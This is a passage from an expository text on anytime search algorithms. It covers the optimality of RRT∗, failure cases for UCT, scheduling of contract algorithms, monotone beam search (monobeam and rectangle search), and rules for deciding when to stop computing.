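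RRT only adds to its tree, so the shortest path in it never gets longer. But *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2011) proved that under mild conditions the length of that path converges, with probability one, to a value above the optimum. RRT links each new position to the nearest one in the tree, which may not give the shortest path from the start, and it never revises a link.

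Suppose a robot on an open floor moves at most 4.5 m per step. The first sample, A, is 3 m north of the start, and the second, B, is 4 m east of A. RRT reaches B through A, a path of 7 m, although B is 5 m from the start in a straight line. A third sample, C, falls 2 m east and 1 m north of the start. RRT links C to the start but leaves B connected through A, so every branch that later grows from B includes the 2 m detour.

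Karaman and Frazzoli's RRT∗ links each new position to whichever of its neighbours, the positions in the tree within a certain radius, gives it the shortest total path. The rewiring step then checks whether any of those neighbours would have a shorter path through the new position and, if so, replaces the neighbour's old link. With a radius of 4.5 m, adding C gives B a shorter path of 5.06 m, so RRT∗ deletes the link from A to B and links B to C.

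The radius shrinks as the tree grows, in proportion to (log *n*/*n*)^(1/*d*) for *n* positions in *d* dimensions. Each new position then has on the order of log *n* neighbours to check, which keeps the total work within a constant factor of RRT's. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that the best path's length converges to the optimum with probability one. The length normally never reaches the optimum, because the optimal path is a thin line that a finite number of random samples will miss.

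RRT improves steadily but does not converge to the optimum. PRM∗, another of Karaman and Frazzoli's algorithms, does converge, but its path can get longer along the way. It draws a batch of *n* samples and links those within a radius that depends on *n*, so a larger batch can lose links that a smaller one had and return a longer path.

Eight years later, *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT∗* (Solovey, Janson and colleagues, 2019) identified a gap in the proof for RRT∗. The original proof covers a near-optimal path with a chain of small balls and shows that, for each pair of neighbouring balls, some sample lands in the first and a later one lands in the second. But the samples that do this for balls one and two may differ from those for balls two and three, so there may be no series of samples that runs through the whole chain in order. RRT∗ can then link part of the chain backwards,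 and because rewiring is local, one new sample won't reverse those links.

Solovey and colleagues give a new proof for a larger radius, with the exponent 1/(*d* + 1) instead of 1/*d*. For a million positions in six dimensions, ignoring constants, this radius is about 30% larger and includes about five times as many neighbours. Their conclusion is also slightly weaker. For any chosen ε between 0 and 1, the probability that the path is at most 1 + ε times the optimal length tends to 1 if the constant in the radius is large enough. The constant required depends on the length of the optimal path, which is not known in advance.

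Test runs could not have settled whether the original theorem was true, because any finite record of path lengths is consistent with both convergence and non-convergence. Convergence alone also doesn't determine how fast the path improves. *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods* (2020), a survey, still expected further work on convergence rates.

### Monte Carlo tree search

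Monte Carlo tree search chooses an action, such as a move in a game, by simulating many sequences of actions and averaging the rewards. Its best-known form is UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a method that would have a small error probability if stopped early and would converge to the best action if left running.

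UCT starts each simulated sequence, or episode, from the current position. At every position it reaches, it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

*X*ₐ + √(2 ln *N* / *n*ₐ),

where *X*ₐ is the average reward after that action so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *n*ₐ is the number of times the search has chosen *a* there. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often. Suppose that after 100 visits one action averages 0.6 over 80 tries and another averages 0.5 over 20. Their totals are 0.94 and 1.18, so UCT tries the second action next. At the end of the episode it updates the averages and counts along the way. When time runs out, it returns the first action with the highest average.

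UCT's averages are estimates, and its leading action can change from the right one to the wrong one. It therefore lacks even the guarantee that a stored incumbent gives. If UCT cuts episodes short and scores the last position with an evaluation function, its averages also depend on how good that function is.

Kocsis and Szepesvári give a proof sketch that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, the probability of returning a wrong action goes to zero as a power of the number of episodes. In their bound for the choice at the root, that power is (ρ/2)(δ/36)², where δ is the gap in value between the best action and the runner-up, and ρ is a positive constant they don't specify. If δ is 0.1 and ρ is 1, halving the bound takes 2²⁵⁹²⁰⁰ times as many episodes.

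UCT did far better than that in their experiments. On random two-player games with two moves per position and 20 levels, it settled on the correct move after about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta, the standard exact method. The number of episodes needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. Sampling moves uniformly levelled off at a substantial error rate.

Random games may be easy for UCT, however. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree on which it does terribly. The search faces *D* successive choices to leave or continue. With *D* = 5, leaving at the first choice gives a reward of 0.8, and leaving later gives 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0. Continuing all five times gives 1. Until the search first reaches the end, the rewards it has seen favor leaving immediately.

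It continues past an exit only when the bonus makes up for a difference of at least 1/*D* in average reward. Let *m*_d be the number of episodes that have continued at least *d* times. In the episode that first reaches the end, √(2 ln *m*_(d−1) / *m*_d) must be at least 1/*D*, and therefore

*m*_(d−1) ≥ exp(*m*_d / 2*D*²).

Applying this once for each choice, from the end of the chain back to the start, gives a tower of exponentials. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the original proof, which overlooked that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the growth begins only once *m*_d is large. For *D* = 32, the corrected formula still gives a tower of 14 exponentials, and the first two already exceed exp(10²⁴) episodes. Checking every leaf of the same tree would take about 4.3 billion episodes.

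Orseau and Munos extend the argument to the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors, the Go and chess programs that guide tree search with a neural network. For *D* = 32 and a typical exploration setting, their formula gives at least 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ episodes. This assumes the network rates both actions equally at every choice, so a network that favoured continuing could need far fewer. The result also doesn't apply to a program that detects finished sequences and never repeats them, so they suggest imagining a tree that never ends.

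Coquelin and Munos trace the problem to the bonus. The average reward below a position includes the poor choices the search has made there, so the average plus the bonus can be far below the reward of the best continuation. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue more broadly that UCT, despite its popularity, is unlikely to be the best fit for choosing actions one at a time.

### Taking the bound from elsewhere

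A user can add a certificate to any of these searches by separately proving a bound on the optimum, such as the 14 km lower bound for the van's round trip. For the robot on the open floor, the straight-line distance to B is 5 m, so RRT∗'s 5.06 m path is at most 1.3% too long. But this bound doesn't tighten as RRT∗ runs. If a wall makes the shortest possible path 8 m long, the certified ratio can never fall below 1.6, however close the path comes to optimal.

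Coquelin and Munos describe a tree search whose upper bound does tighten. Their Flat-UCB adds a bonus to the estimated value of each leaf and gives every other position the highest total among the leaves below it. With a probability that the user sets in advance, the total at the root stays above the best achievable average reward throughout the run, so the gap between this bound and the incumbent's estimated value indicates how much may be left to gain. But an unvisited leaf could give the maximum reward, so without further assumptions the bound cannot fall below that maximum until the search has visited all 2ᴰ leaves.

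## Making fixed-budget searches interruptible and monotone

RRT∗ and UCT can stop at any time, but many useful searches require a budget set in advance, such as the number of samples for PRM∗ or the width for beam search. If such a search is stopped early, it may have nothing to return, and a larger budget may produce a worse answer. Both problems have general solutions, but those solutions have drawbacks.

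### Running a contract algorithm again and again

In 1991 Russell and Zilberstein proposed a way to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The program runs the algorithm with a budget of 1, then restarts it with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, it returns the answer from the longest run that has finished.

Suppose a route planner needs its running time set in advance, so a user runs it for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 minutes. The 16-minute run finishes after 31 minutes in total, and the 32-minute run after 63. If the user stops the planner after an hour, they get the tour from the 16-minute run, though three more minutes would have given them the tour from the 32-minute run.

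The worst time to interrupt is just before a run finishes, because the program has spent the time but doesn't have the answer yet. Just before the run of length 2ᵏ finishes, the elapsed time is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1,

and the longest finished run has length 2ᵏ⁻¹. Dividing one by the other gives

(2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ᵏ⁻¹,

which approaches 4 as the runs get longer. The acceleration ratio of a schedule is the largest value this fraction can approach, over all interruption times. With an acceleration ratio of 4, the planner would need a processor four times as fast to be sure of matching a planner that knew the deadline.

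Doubling is the best constant growth rate. If each run is *a* times as long as the one before, the acceleration ratio is *a*²/(*a* − 1), which is 4 at *a* = 2 and 4.5 at both *a* = 1.5 and *a* = 3. With slower growth, the earlier runs take up too much of the total time, and with faster growth, an interruption can waste too much time spent on an unfinished run.

Irregular schedules can't do better either. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that 4 is the minimum on a single processor. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, give a more general proof, which is short in the case of one processor. Assume that each run is longer than the last, since a shorter one would be wasted. Let *H*ₖ be the total length of the first *k* runs, and let *P*ₖ = *H*ₖ₊₁/*H*ₖ. If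 the schedule has acceleration ratio *R*, then *H*ₖ₊₂ is at most *R* times the length of run *k* + 1, which is *H*ₖ₊₁ − *H*ₖ. Dividing by *H*ₖ₊₁ gives

*P*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *R*(1 − 1/*P*ₖ).

Suppose that at some step *P* doesn't fall, and call its new value *c*. Then *c* ≤ *R*(1 − 1/*c*), so *R* ≥ *c*²/(*c* − 1). If *P* falls at every step, it approaches a limit, and the same inequality holds with *c* as the limit. In both cases *R* is at least 4, because

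*c*²/(*c* − 1) − 4 = (*c* − 2)²/(*c* − 1) ≥ 0.

Under mild assumptions, doubling schedules are the only ones that achieve 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025).

More processors reduce the loss. Bernstein and colleagues assign runs to *m* processors in rotation, making each run (*m* + 1)^(1/*m*) times as long as the one before. They prove that this schedule is optimal and that its acceleration ratio is

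(*m* + 1)^((*m* + 1)/*m*) / *m*.

The formula gives 4 for one processor, 2.60 for two, 1.87 for four and 1.48 for eight. The ratio is higher for a system that works on several problems at once and may have to answer any one of them. With two problems on one processor, the best possible ratio is 6.75. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) proves the general formula for any number of problems and processors.

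The factor of four is a loss of time, and the resulting loss of quality depends on the algorithm's performance profile. If returns diminish quickly, the algorithm may produce nearly as good an answer in a quarter of the time. The analysis assumes that every run starts from scratch, but Bernstein and colleagues point out that some algorithms can save information from one run to speed up the next.

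### Using a predicted deadline

The proof that 4 is optimal allows the interruption to come at the worst possible moment, but users often have some idea of when they will need an answer. Angelopoulos and Kamali, in *Contract Scheduling with Predictions*, rescale the schedule so that one run finishes exactly at the predicted time. If the user expects to stop after 60 minutes, the planner can multiply the length of every run by 60/63. The 32-minute run then takes 30.5 minutes and finishes at the 60-minute mark.

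With this method, the ratio of elapsed time to longest finished run is at most 2 if the prediction is correct and at most 4 if it is wrong. No schedule that keeps the worst case at 4 can guarantee less than 2 for a correct prediction. Making each run three times as long as the last lowers the ratio for a correct prediction to 1.5 but raises the worst case to 4.5.

But a tiny error in the prediction can remove the whole benefit. If the user stops the planner one second before the hour, the last run is unfinished, and the longest finished run took only 15.2 minutes. The ratio rises from just under 2 to 3.9. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore suggest finishing the long run a little early. If the planner schedules that run to end at 54 minutes, the run takes 27.4 minutes. The ratio is then 2.19 when the user stops on the hour, and at most 2.41 if the prediction is wrong by up to 10% in either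 direction. For longer schedules the limit is about 2.44. When the only information about the error is that it is at most 10%, no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 has a better guarantee.

Predictions can also take other forms. Angelopoulos and Kamali consider answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the interruption will come within certain intervals. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) covers a list of possible stopping times and a probability distribution over them. The table gives the best ratio a scheduler can guarantee when the prediction is correct, while keeping the worst-case ratio at 4.

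| What the scheduler knows | Best guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| One yes/no answer | 2.83 |
| Two yes/no answers | 2.38 |
| Two possible stopping times | 2.83 |
| A probability distribution over stopping times | 2.77 |
| The exact stopping time | 2 |

For a distribution of stopping times, the ratio is the average stopping time divided by the average length of the longest finished run. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for the hardest distribution, the optimal schedule gets worse only gradually as the prediction error grows, unlike a schedule tuned to a single time.

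Angelopoulos and Simon (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings*, study a closely related problem, online bidding, in which a player makes increasing bids until one reaches an unknown target, and pays the sum of the bids. They show how to find the best sequence of bids for a given probability distribution over targets when the player accepts a worst-case ratio of cost to target above 4. Randomly rescaling the bids lowers the best possible ratio of expected cost to target from 4 to *e*, about 2.72. They also apply their approach to contract scheduling, where it lets the scheduler revise its plan between runs if a new prediction puts the deadline later.

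### Why a wider beam can do worse

All these results assume that a longer run of the contract algorithm gives an answer at least as good as a shorter one. For example, after an hour of the doubling schedule, the user should have an answer at least as good as a 15-minute run would give. By then the planner has finished a 16-minute run, so this holds only if the extra minute didn't make the answer worse.

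Beam search violates this assumption. At each level it ranks the new partial solutions by *g* + *h*, as A∗ does, and keeps only the best *k*. It stops at the first level where it finds a complete solution and returns the one with the lowest *g* at that level. A larger beam width *k* takes more time and memory, so *k* is effectively the search's budget.

Suppose the van can drive from the depot to junction A or junction B. From A it can drive only to C, while from B it can drive to D or E. C, D and E each have a road to the customer.

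| Junction | Reached from | Estimated total (*g* + *h*) | Shortest real route through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Depot | 5 km | 10 km |
| B | Depot | 6 km | 14 km |
| C | A | 9 km | 10 km |
| D | B | 7 km | 14 km |
| E | B | 8 km | 15 km |

With *k* = 1, the search keeps A, then C, and finds the 10 km route. With *k* = 2, it keeps A and B, then keeps D and E over C because their estimates are lower. Without C, the best route it can find is 14 km. With *k* = 3, it keeps C, D and E and finds the 10 km route again. The estimates are admissible at every junction, but much too low at D and E. Lemons and colleagues call such junctions "cuckoo nodes", after the chicks that push other birds' eggs out of the nest.

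A wider beam can also do worse because it stops sooner. It may find a poor solution at a shallow level and return it, while a narrower beam that misses this solution continues and finds a better one deeper in the search.

These failures are common. In Lemons and colleagues' tests on the 15-puzzle, an average of 30% of widths did worse than the width just below, with a range of 5% to 44% across instances. They note that this is close to chance if the possible outcomes are a higher, lower or unchanged solution cost.

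Larger increases in width still tend to lower solution cost. *CayleyPy RL* (2025) describes beam searches on permutation puzzles in which each width was double the last. Wider beams solved more of the puzzles and somewhat reduced the median solution length, though a median can fall even while some individual solutions get longer. In machine translation, wider beams can lower translation quality, which is a separate problem from higher solution cost.

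### Monobeam

Lemons and colleagues' algorithm, monobeam, guarantees that a wider beam never returns a costlier solution. It numbers the places on the beam as slots and fills the next level's slots in order. For each slot, it does the following:

1. It expands the partial solution in that slot of the current level and adds the results to a pool of candidates.
2. It moves the candidate with the lowest *g* + *h* from the pool into the same slot of the next level.

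The pool starts empty at each level, so slot 1 can only receive a child of slot 1. Slot 2 can receive a child of slot 1 or slot 2, and so on.

On the van's new map with two slots, monobeam first expands the depot, adds A and B to the pool, and puts A into slot 1 of the next level. Slot 2 of the current level is empty, so it adds nothing to the pool, and monobeam puts B into slot 2 of the next level. At that level, monobeam expands A, which adds only C to the pool, and puts C into slot 1. It then expands B, which adds D and E, puts D into slot 2, and discards E. Monobeam keeps C because it fills slot 1 before D and E enter the pool. The search then finds routes of 10 km through C and 14 km through D, and returns the 10 km route.

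The proof uses induction to show that each slot holds the same partial solution at every width large enough to include that slot. At the start, the depot is in slot 1 at every width. If the slots agree at one level, then slot 1 also agrees at the next level, because it depends only on the children of the previous level's slot 1. If slots 1 to *c* − 1 agree at the new level, then monobeam has the same candidates for slot *c* at every width and makes the same choice. Those candidates are the children of the previous level's slots 1 to *c* that it hasn't yet used. A beam of width *k* + 1 is therefore a beam of width *k* with one extra slot.

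This alone isn't enough, because the wider search could still stop too early. Monobeam stores its best solution as an incumbent and continues until every *g* + *h* on the beam is at least the incumbent's cost. If the heuristic is admissible, none of the remaining partial solutions can lead to a cheaper one. The narrower search has only a subset of them, so it can't find a cheaper solution by continuing either. Monobeam can also discard any partial solution whose *g* + *h* is at least the incumbent's cost and still keep the guarantee.

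Two routes often lead to the same place, and ordinary beam search discards the second if its *g* + *h* is no lower than the first's. In monobeam, this rule would let a higher slot interfere with a lower one. If slot 2 reaches a junction first and slot 1 reaches it later by a longer route, the rule could discard slot 1's copy. If better-looking candidates then displace the continuation of slot 2's copy, the search loses a route that a beam of width 1 would have followed. Lemons and colleagues give an example in which width 1 finds a solution and width 2 finds none. Monobeam therefore records the slot from which it expands each place and treats later copies as duplicates only in that slot or higher ones, so slot 1 keeps its copy even if slot 2 has found a shorter route.

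In return, Monobeam can't always keep the *k* best-looking candidates. On the standard 15-puzzle, it was generally slower and found longer solutions than ordinary beam search at the lowest widths, but the difference disappeared as the beam got wider. On block-stacking problems, it did noticeably worse at widths of 30, 100 and 300. It did slightly better at low widths when sorting stacks of 20 pancakes, and often much better on 15-puzzles where some tiles cost more to move than others. Lemons and colleagues describe the overall penalty as "noticeable but modest".

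The ranking of partial solutions made a much bigger difference than the guarantee. In one version of the 15-puzzle, the cost of moving a tile equals its number. Ordinary beam search with a width of 100 typically found solutions 25,533 moves long, with an average cost of 85,843. When Lemons and colleagues ranked partial solutions by estimated number of moves instead of estimated cost, the solutions took 86 moves and cost 622 on average.

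The guarantee also assumes the wider search can finish. Lemons and colleagues gave each search 7.5 GB of memory. In two of the unequal-cost versions, monobeam solved every puzzle at width 10,000 but failed on some at 30,000 and 100,000. Another weakness is that the lowest slots stay empty for the rest of the run if they reach dead ends. Refilling them from higher slots could bring the cuckoo nodes back.

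### Rectangle search

Monobeam still needs a beam width set in advance. Rectangle search, also by Lemons and colleagues, widens the beam as it runs. It keeps a separate list of unexpanded partial solutions for each depth. Pass *i* expands one more partial solution at each of the first *i* − 1 depths and *i* at depth *i*. The third pass, for example, expands one more at depths 1 and 2 and three at depth 3. After *i* passes, the search has expanded *i* partial solutions at each of *i* depths, unless some lists have run out.

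On the van's map, with the lists ranked by *g* + *h*, the first pass expands A. The second expands B, then D and E, and finds the 14 km route. Beam search made the same mistake with *k* = 2, but rectangle search still has C on its list for depth 2. The third pass expands C and finds the 10 km route. Like triangle search, rectangle search never discards its only way to a better solution, so with an admissible heuristic and enough time and memory, its last solution is optimal.

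Rectangle search doesn't follow monobeam's slot order when it first reaches a new depth. It doesn't need to, because a longer run continues a shorter one and the incumbent never gets worse.

To estimate how much extra work comes from not knowing the right width, Lemons and colleagues analyse a stricter variant that follows the slot order. Suppose monobeam, ranking by estimated number of moves, would find a solution at depth 50 in slot 10. With the width set to 10, it would make about 500 expansions. The strict variant would make at most 1,960 more, because it widens to about 50 on the way down. In general, the extra work grows no faster than the square of the depth or the slot number, whichever is larger.

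This waste is greatest when solutions are deep and the heuristic is accurate enough to lead almost straight to them. A setting called the aspect lets rectangle search add more than one new depth on each pass. Lemons and colleagues tested values of 1 and 500. With the better of the two, rectangle search was competitive with fixed-width beam searches on most of their problems, but both settings did worse on the larger robot-vacuum problems where every move costs the same.

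### Keeping the best answer or nesting the runs

A simpler way to make beam search anytime is to repeat it at increasing widths and keep the best solution found so far. The version of Complete Anytime Beam Search that Lemons and colleagues compared with rectangle search does this, doubling the width after each run. On the van's map, it finds the 10 km route at width 1 and keeps it when width 2 finds a 14 km route. The same method works with any fixed-budget algorithm whose answers a program can score. If running time is proportional to width, all the runs together take about twice as long as the last one.

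However, keeping an incumbent guarantees only that the returned solution is at least as good as those found at the widths already tried. If the program starts at width 2 and the user stops it after that run, it returns the 14 km route, although width 1 would have found the 10 km one. The factor of four also no longer applies to quality. Someone who knew the deadline might have chosen a width that the doubling schedule skips, such as 3 or 6, and found a better solution than any run on the schedule.

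Monobeam avoids this by nesting the runs, so a wider search contains every narrower one. A run at width 8 is at least as good as a run at any width from 1 to 7, including the ones the schedule skipped. If running time is proportional to width, doubling monobeam's width with each run restores the full guarantee. After any amount of time, the user has a solution at least as good as monobeam would have found at any width it could finish in a quarter of that time.

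Nesting only part of the process gives a weaker guarantee. Incremental Beam Search, an earlier algorithm that Lemons and colleagues discuss, saves its previous search so it can widen the beam without repeating work. Its solutions improve within one execution, but a new execution with a larger maximum width can return a worse one.

Nesting is usually harder to arrange than keeping an incumbent. Monobeam needed new rules for selection, stopping and duplicates, as well as an admissible heuristic. Nesting is easy for best-of-*n*, where a fresh run of nine samples can score lower than a run of four only because it draws different candidates. If both runs use the same sequence of random choices, their first four candidates are identical, so the larger run can never score lower.

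## Deciding when to stop searching

An interruptible search whose incumbent never gets worse still needs a rule for when to stop, because longer runs delay the result and use more electricity, money or, for a language model, tokens (the pieces of text it generates). A van that waits an hour for a shorter route, for example, leaves an hour late. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, trace the problem to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that the aim is to find the best-return decision "net of computational costs".

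### Putting a price on time

A time-dependent utility function *u*(*q*, *t*) gives the value of an answer of quality *q* that arrives at time *t*. Horvitz divided this value into two parts in 1987. One is the benefit of knowing more about the problem, and the other is the harm done by the computation itself, mainly through delay. In the simplest case the second part is just subtracted from the first:

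*u*(*q*, *t*) = *v*(*q*) − *c*(*t*).

Suppose quality after *t* minutes of search is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, and each minute reduces utility by 0.1. Net utility is then 1 − e⁻ᵗ − 0.1*t*. It peaks when the rate of quality gain, e⁻ᵗ, falls to 0.1 per minute, at *t* = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 minutes.

| Stop after (minutes) | Quality | Cost of time | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
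| 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Doubling the penalty per minute to 0.2 only reduces the best stopping time to 1.61 minutes. If the penalty is 1 or more, the search isn't worth starting.

To weigh further search against delay, a stopping rule needs an estimate of how harmful the delay is. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, estimated this for emergency medicine by asking a physician about hypothetical gambles. A patient with an acute illness can either be treated after a delay of *t* or take a gamble that cures the illness instantly but carries some risk of immediate, painless death. The risk that makes the two options equally attractive measures how bad it is to wait until *t*, and the increase in that risk between two times measures the harm of waiting from the first to the second.

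Horvitz and Rutledge fitted some of these answers with a straight line and others with exponential decay. Exponential decay multiplies the answer's value by a shrinking factor instead of subtracting from it, so a minute's delay removes more value when the answer is good. In the example above, replacing the subtraction with a factor of e^(−0.1*t*) changes the best stopping time only slightly, to 2.40 minutes.

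### The value of more computation

The expected value of computation is the expected gain in utility from computing longer before acting, minus the utility lost by spending that time. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman define it this way in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) and credit the underlying idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who distinguished between kinds of rationality by whether they account for the time and resources used in reasoning. An ideal controller stops as soon as the expected value of computation is no longer positive.

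More precision is valuable only if it might change a decision. Horvitz and colleagues consider a 75-year-old patient who suddenly has trouble breathing. A mechanical ventilator could save her if she is in respiratory failure, but it could harm her if she isn't. Suppose ventilation is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above 50%, and a program has narrowed that probability to between 20% and 60%, with every value in that range equally likely. The mean is 40%, so a doctor who has to act now shouldn't ventilate.

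The exact probability would change this decision only if it were above 50%, and there is a one-in-four chance of that. If each percentage point above the threshold makes ventilation one unit better than the alternative, the average gain in those cases is 5 units. Knowing the exact probability is therefore worth 1.25 units, before subtracting the loss from waiting for it. If the range narrows to between 20% and 45%, further computation is worth nothing, although the probability is still quite uncertain.

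Horvitz and Rutledge's program, Protos, makes this comparison repeatedly while it tightens the bounds on a probability. The threshold also changes, because ventilation helps less the longer a patient in respiratory failure has gone without it. In one simplified case, Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the ventilator. Horvitz and Rutledge then computed the exact probability, which supported the same decision.

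### When progress is uncertain

Few searches follow a curve as smooth as 1 − e⁻ᵗ. A probabilistic performance profile, Pr(*q* | *t*), gives the probability that the search has reached quality *q* after time *t*. The simplest way to use one is to choose the running time in advance, by finding the *t* that maximises

Σ Pr(*q* | *t*) · *u*(*q*, *t*),

where the sum is over all quality levels.

Suppose a route planner starts with an answer of quality 0.50. In each minute it spends at 0.50, it has an even chance of reaching 0.60 and otherwise stays there. From 0.60 it always reaches 0.90 in the next minute. It can run for at most two minutes, and its net utility is the answer's quality minus 0.1 for each minute it runs. The expected net utility is 0.50 with no search, 0.45 after one minute and 0.525 after two, so the best fixed running time is two minutes.

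A controller can do better by checking the quality after the first minute. For this it needs a dynamic performance profile, which gives the probability of each future quality level given the current one. Hansen and Zilberstein use such a profile to work backwards from the last time step. If *V*(*q*, *t*) is the expected utility of making the best decisions from quality *q* and time *t* onwards, then

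*V*(*q*, *t*) = max( *u*(*q*, *t*), Σ Pr(*q*′ | *q*, Δ*t*) · *V*(*q*′, *t* + Δ*t*) ).

The first term is the value of stopping, and the second is the value of continuing for one more step, Δ*t*. For the route planner, the calculation runs from the top of this table to the bottom:

| Minutes so far | Quality | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
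| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The best policy is to run for a minute, then continue only if the quality has reached 0.60. Its expected utility is 0.55, compared with 0.525 for always running for two minutes.

This method is called dynamic programming. With *m* quality levels and *n* time steps, the work grows in proportion to *m*²*n*, because each of the *mn* combinations requires a sum over *m* possible next levels. The controller does this work before the search starts, then only looks up each decision in a table. The policy is optimal if the profile is accurate, the current quality contains all the useful information about future progress, and checking takes no time.

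It often takes time to check how good the current plan is, for example when the check requires a slow simulation. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore extend the programme to choose how long to run next and whether to check the result then or simply stop. If a check lowers utility by 0.01, the route planner's best policy is still to check after one minute, for an expected utility of 0.54. If a check lowers utility by 0.03, the best policy is to run for two minutes without checking.

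### Why looking one step ahead can fail

Protos uses a myopic rule, which is simpler than dynamic programming. It compares acting now with acting after exactly one more step, and stops if the expected improvement doesn't justify the extra computation. For the route planner, this rule compares 0.50 now with an expected 0.45 after a minute, so it stops at once and misses the policy worth 0.55. The first minute is worthwhile only because it may lead to a much more productive second one.

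Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the myopic rule is optimal when its own calculations take negligible time and a step that isn't worth taking is never followed by one that is. With separable utility, the second condition holds if expected gains shrink as quality rises and each further minute of delay subtracts at least as much utility as the last. The smooth example with 1 − e⁻ᵗ satisfies this, but the route planner doesn't, because its expected gain per minute rises from 0.05 at quality 0.50 to 0.30 at quality 0.60. Protos's method for bounding probabilities can also make little progress at first and substantial progress later, so Horvitz suggested looking further ahead.

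A rule can be useful even when its assumptions are false. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald applied the value of computation to each step of a game search as if that step were the last. They show that this assumption is untenable in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

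### Measuring quality during the run

A controller that monitors progress needs a measure of the current solution's quality, which can be hard to get. The length of a tour is easy to measure, but 250 km may be optimal for one set of addresses and terrible for another. The ratio of the tour's length to the optimal length would be more informative, but it requires knowing the optimum, as the primal integral does. Hansen and Zilberstein note that some controllers use a bound on the error instead.

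That substitution can make a controller spend compute on progress the user doesn't need. In the last step of the van's search with Anytime Weighted A∗, the reported bound fell from 1.11 to 1.00 while the route stayed the same. A controller that uses the bound as its measure of quality counts this as an improvement. The step helps a user who wants proof that the route is optimal, but not a driver who only wants a short route.

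### Predicting from the run itself

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, object to measuring profiles in advance because building one often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and any change to the algorithm requires building it again.

Their controller uses data only from the current run. About every tenth of a second, it records the solution quality so far, fits a simple curve to these measurements and extrapolates it. The myopic version stops when the next point on the curve has no higher net utility than the current answer, while the nonmyopic version stops only when this is true of every future point.

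Svegliato and colleagues compared both versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's controllers on tours of 50 to 90 cities. The table gives the range of average utility losses over the five problem sizes.

| Stopping rule | Curve fitted during the run | Profile measured in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmyopic | 1.1–1.6% | 1.8–3.7% |
| Myopic | 14–37% | 34–57% |

Looking further ahead mattered much more than where the prediction came from. But on a robot path planner whose improvements shrink steadily, the myopic version with a fitted curve did nearly as well as the nonmyopic one, as the theory predicts.

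A fitted curve can beat a policy with a proof of optimality because the proof assumes an exact profile, whereas a real profile comes from sample problems, possibly run on a machine with a different speed, and divides time and quality into coarse bands. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction, because Svegliato and colleagues chose the relative weights of quality and time to avoid cases where stopping immediately or never stopping would be best.

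Curve fitting also can't predict whether a large improvement is coming if a search makes no progress for its first minute, because the record looks the same either way. That prediction requires experience with similar problems, which a measured profile provides. Some later controllers learn from such experience by reinforcement learning, and some also adjust the search's settings during the run.

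### Dividing time among several modules

Many systems are made of several anytime algorithms, each using the output of another. *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* (Grass and Zilberstein, 1995) describes a job scheduler with two modules. The first sorts a list of jobs by finishing time, and the second goes down the list, choosing each job that starts after the last chosen job ends. If the first module gets too little time, the second works from a badly sorted list.

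A conditional performance profile describes this dependence by giving a module's output quality as a function of both its running time and its input quality. Grass and Zilberstein found that the second module's results varied much more when the list was badly sorted. Their software combines the two modules' profiles, tries different ways of dividing the time between them, and records the best division for each total time.

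For some profiles, a formula gives the best division. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, considers two modules with qualities 1 − exp(−λ₁*t*) and 1 − exp(−λ₂*t*), where the quality of the whole system is the sum of the two. The best division of a total time *T* gives both modules the same marginal gain, so the first module's share is

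(ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂*T*) / (λ₁ + λ₂).

With λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 1 and three minutes in total, the first module gets 1.23 minutes and the second gets 1.77. The faster module gets less time because its returns diminish sooner. With a total of 0.3 minutes, the formula gives the first module more than the whole budget, so the best choice is to give it all 0.3 minutes.

That answer makes sense only if the qualities can be added together. In a repair system that first diagnoses a fault and then plans the repair, a diagnosis without a plan may be useless. Conditional profiles can represent this, but they make the division harder to calculate.

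Zilberstein proved that finding the best way to divide time among many modules is NP-complete in the strong sense, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, even if all the times and qualities are small whole numbers. Optimising the whole system at once may therefore be practical only for small programs.

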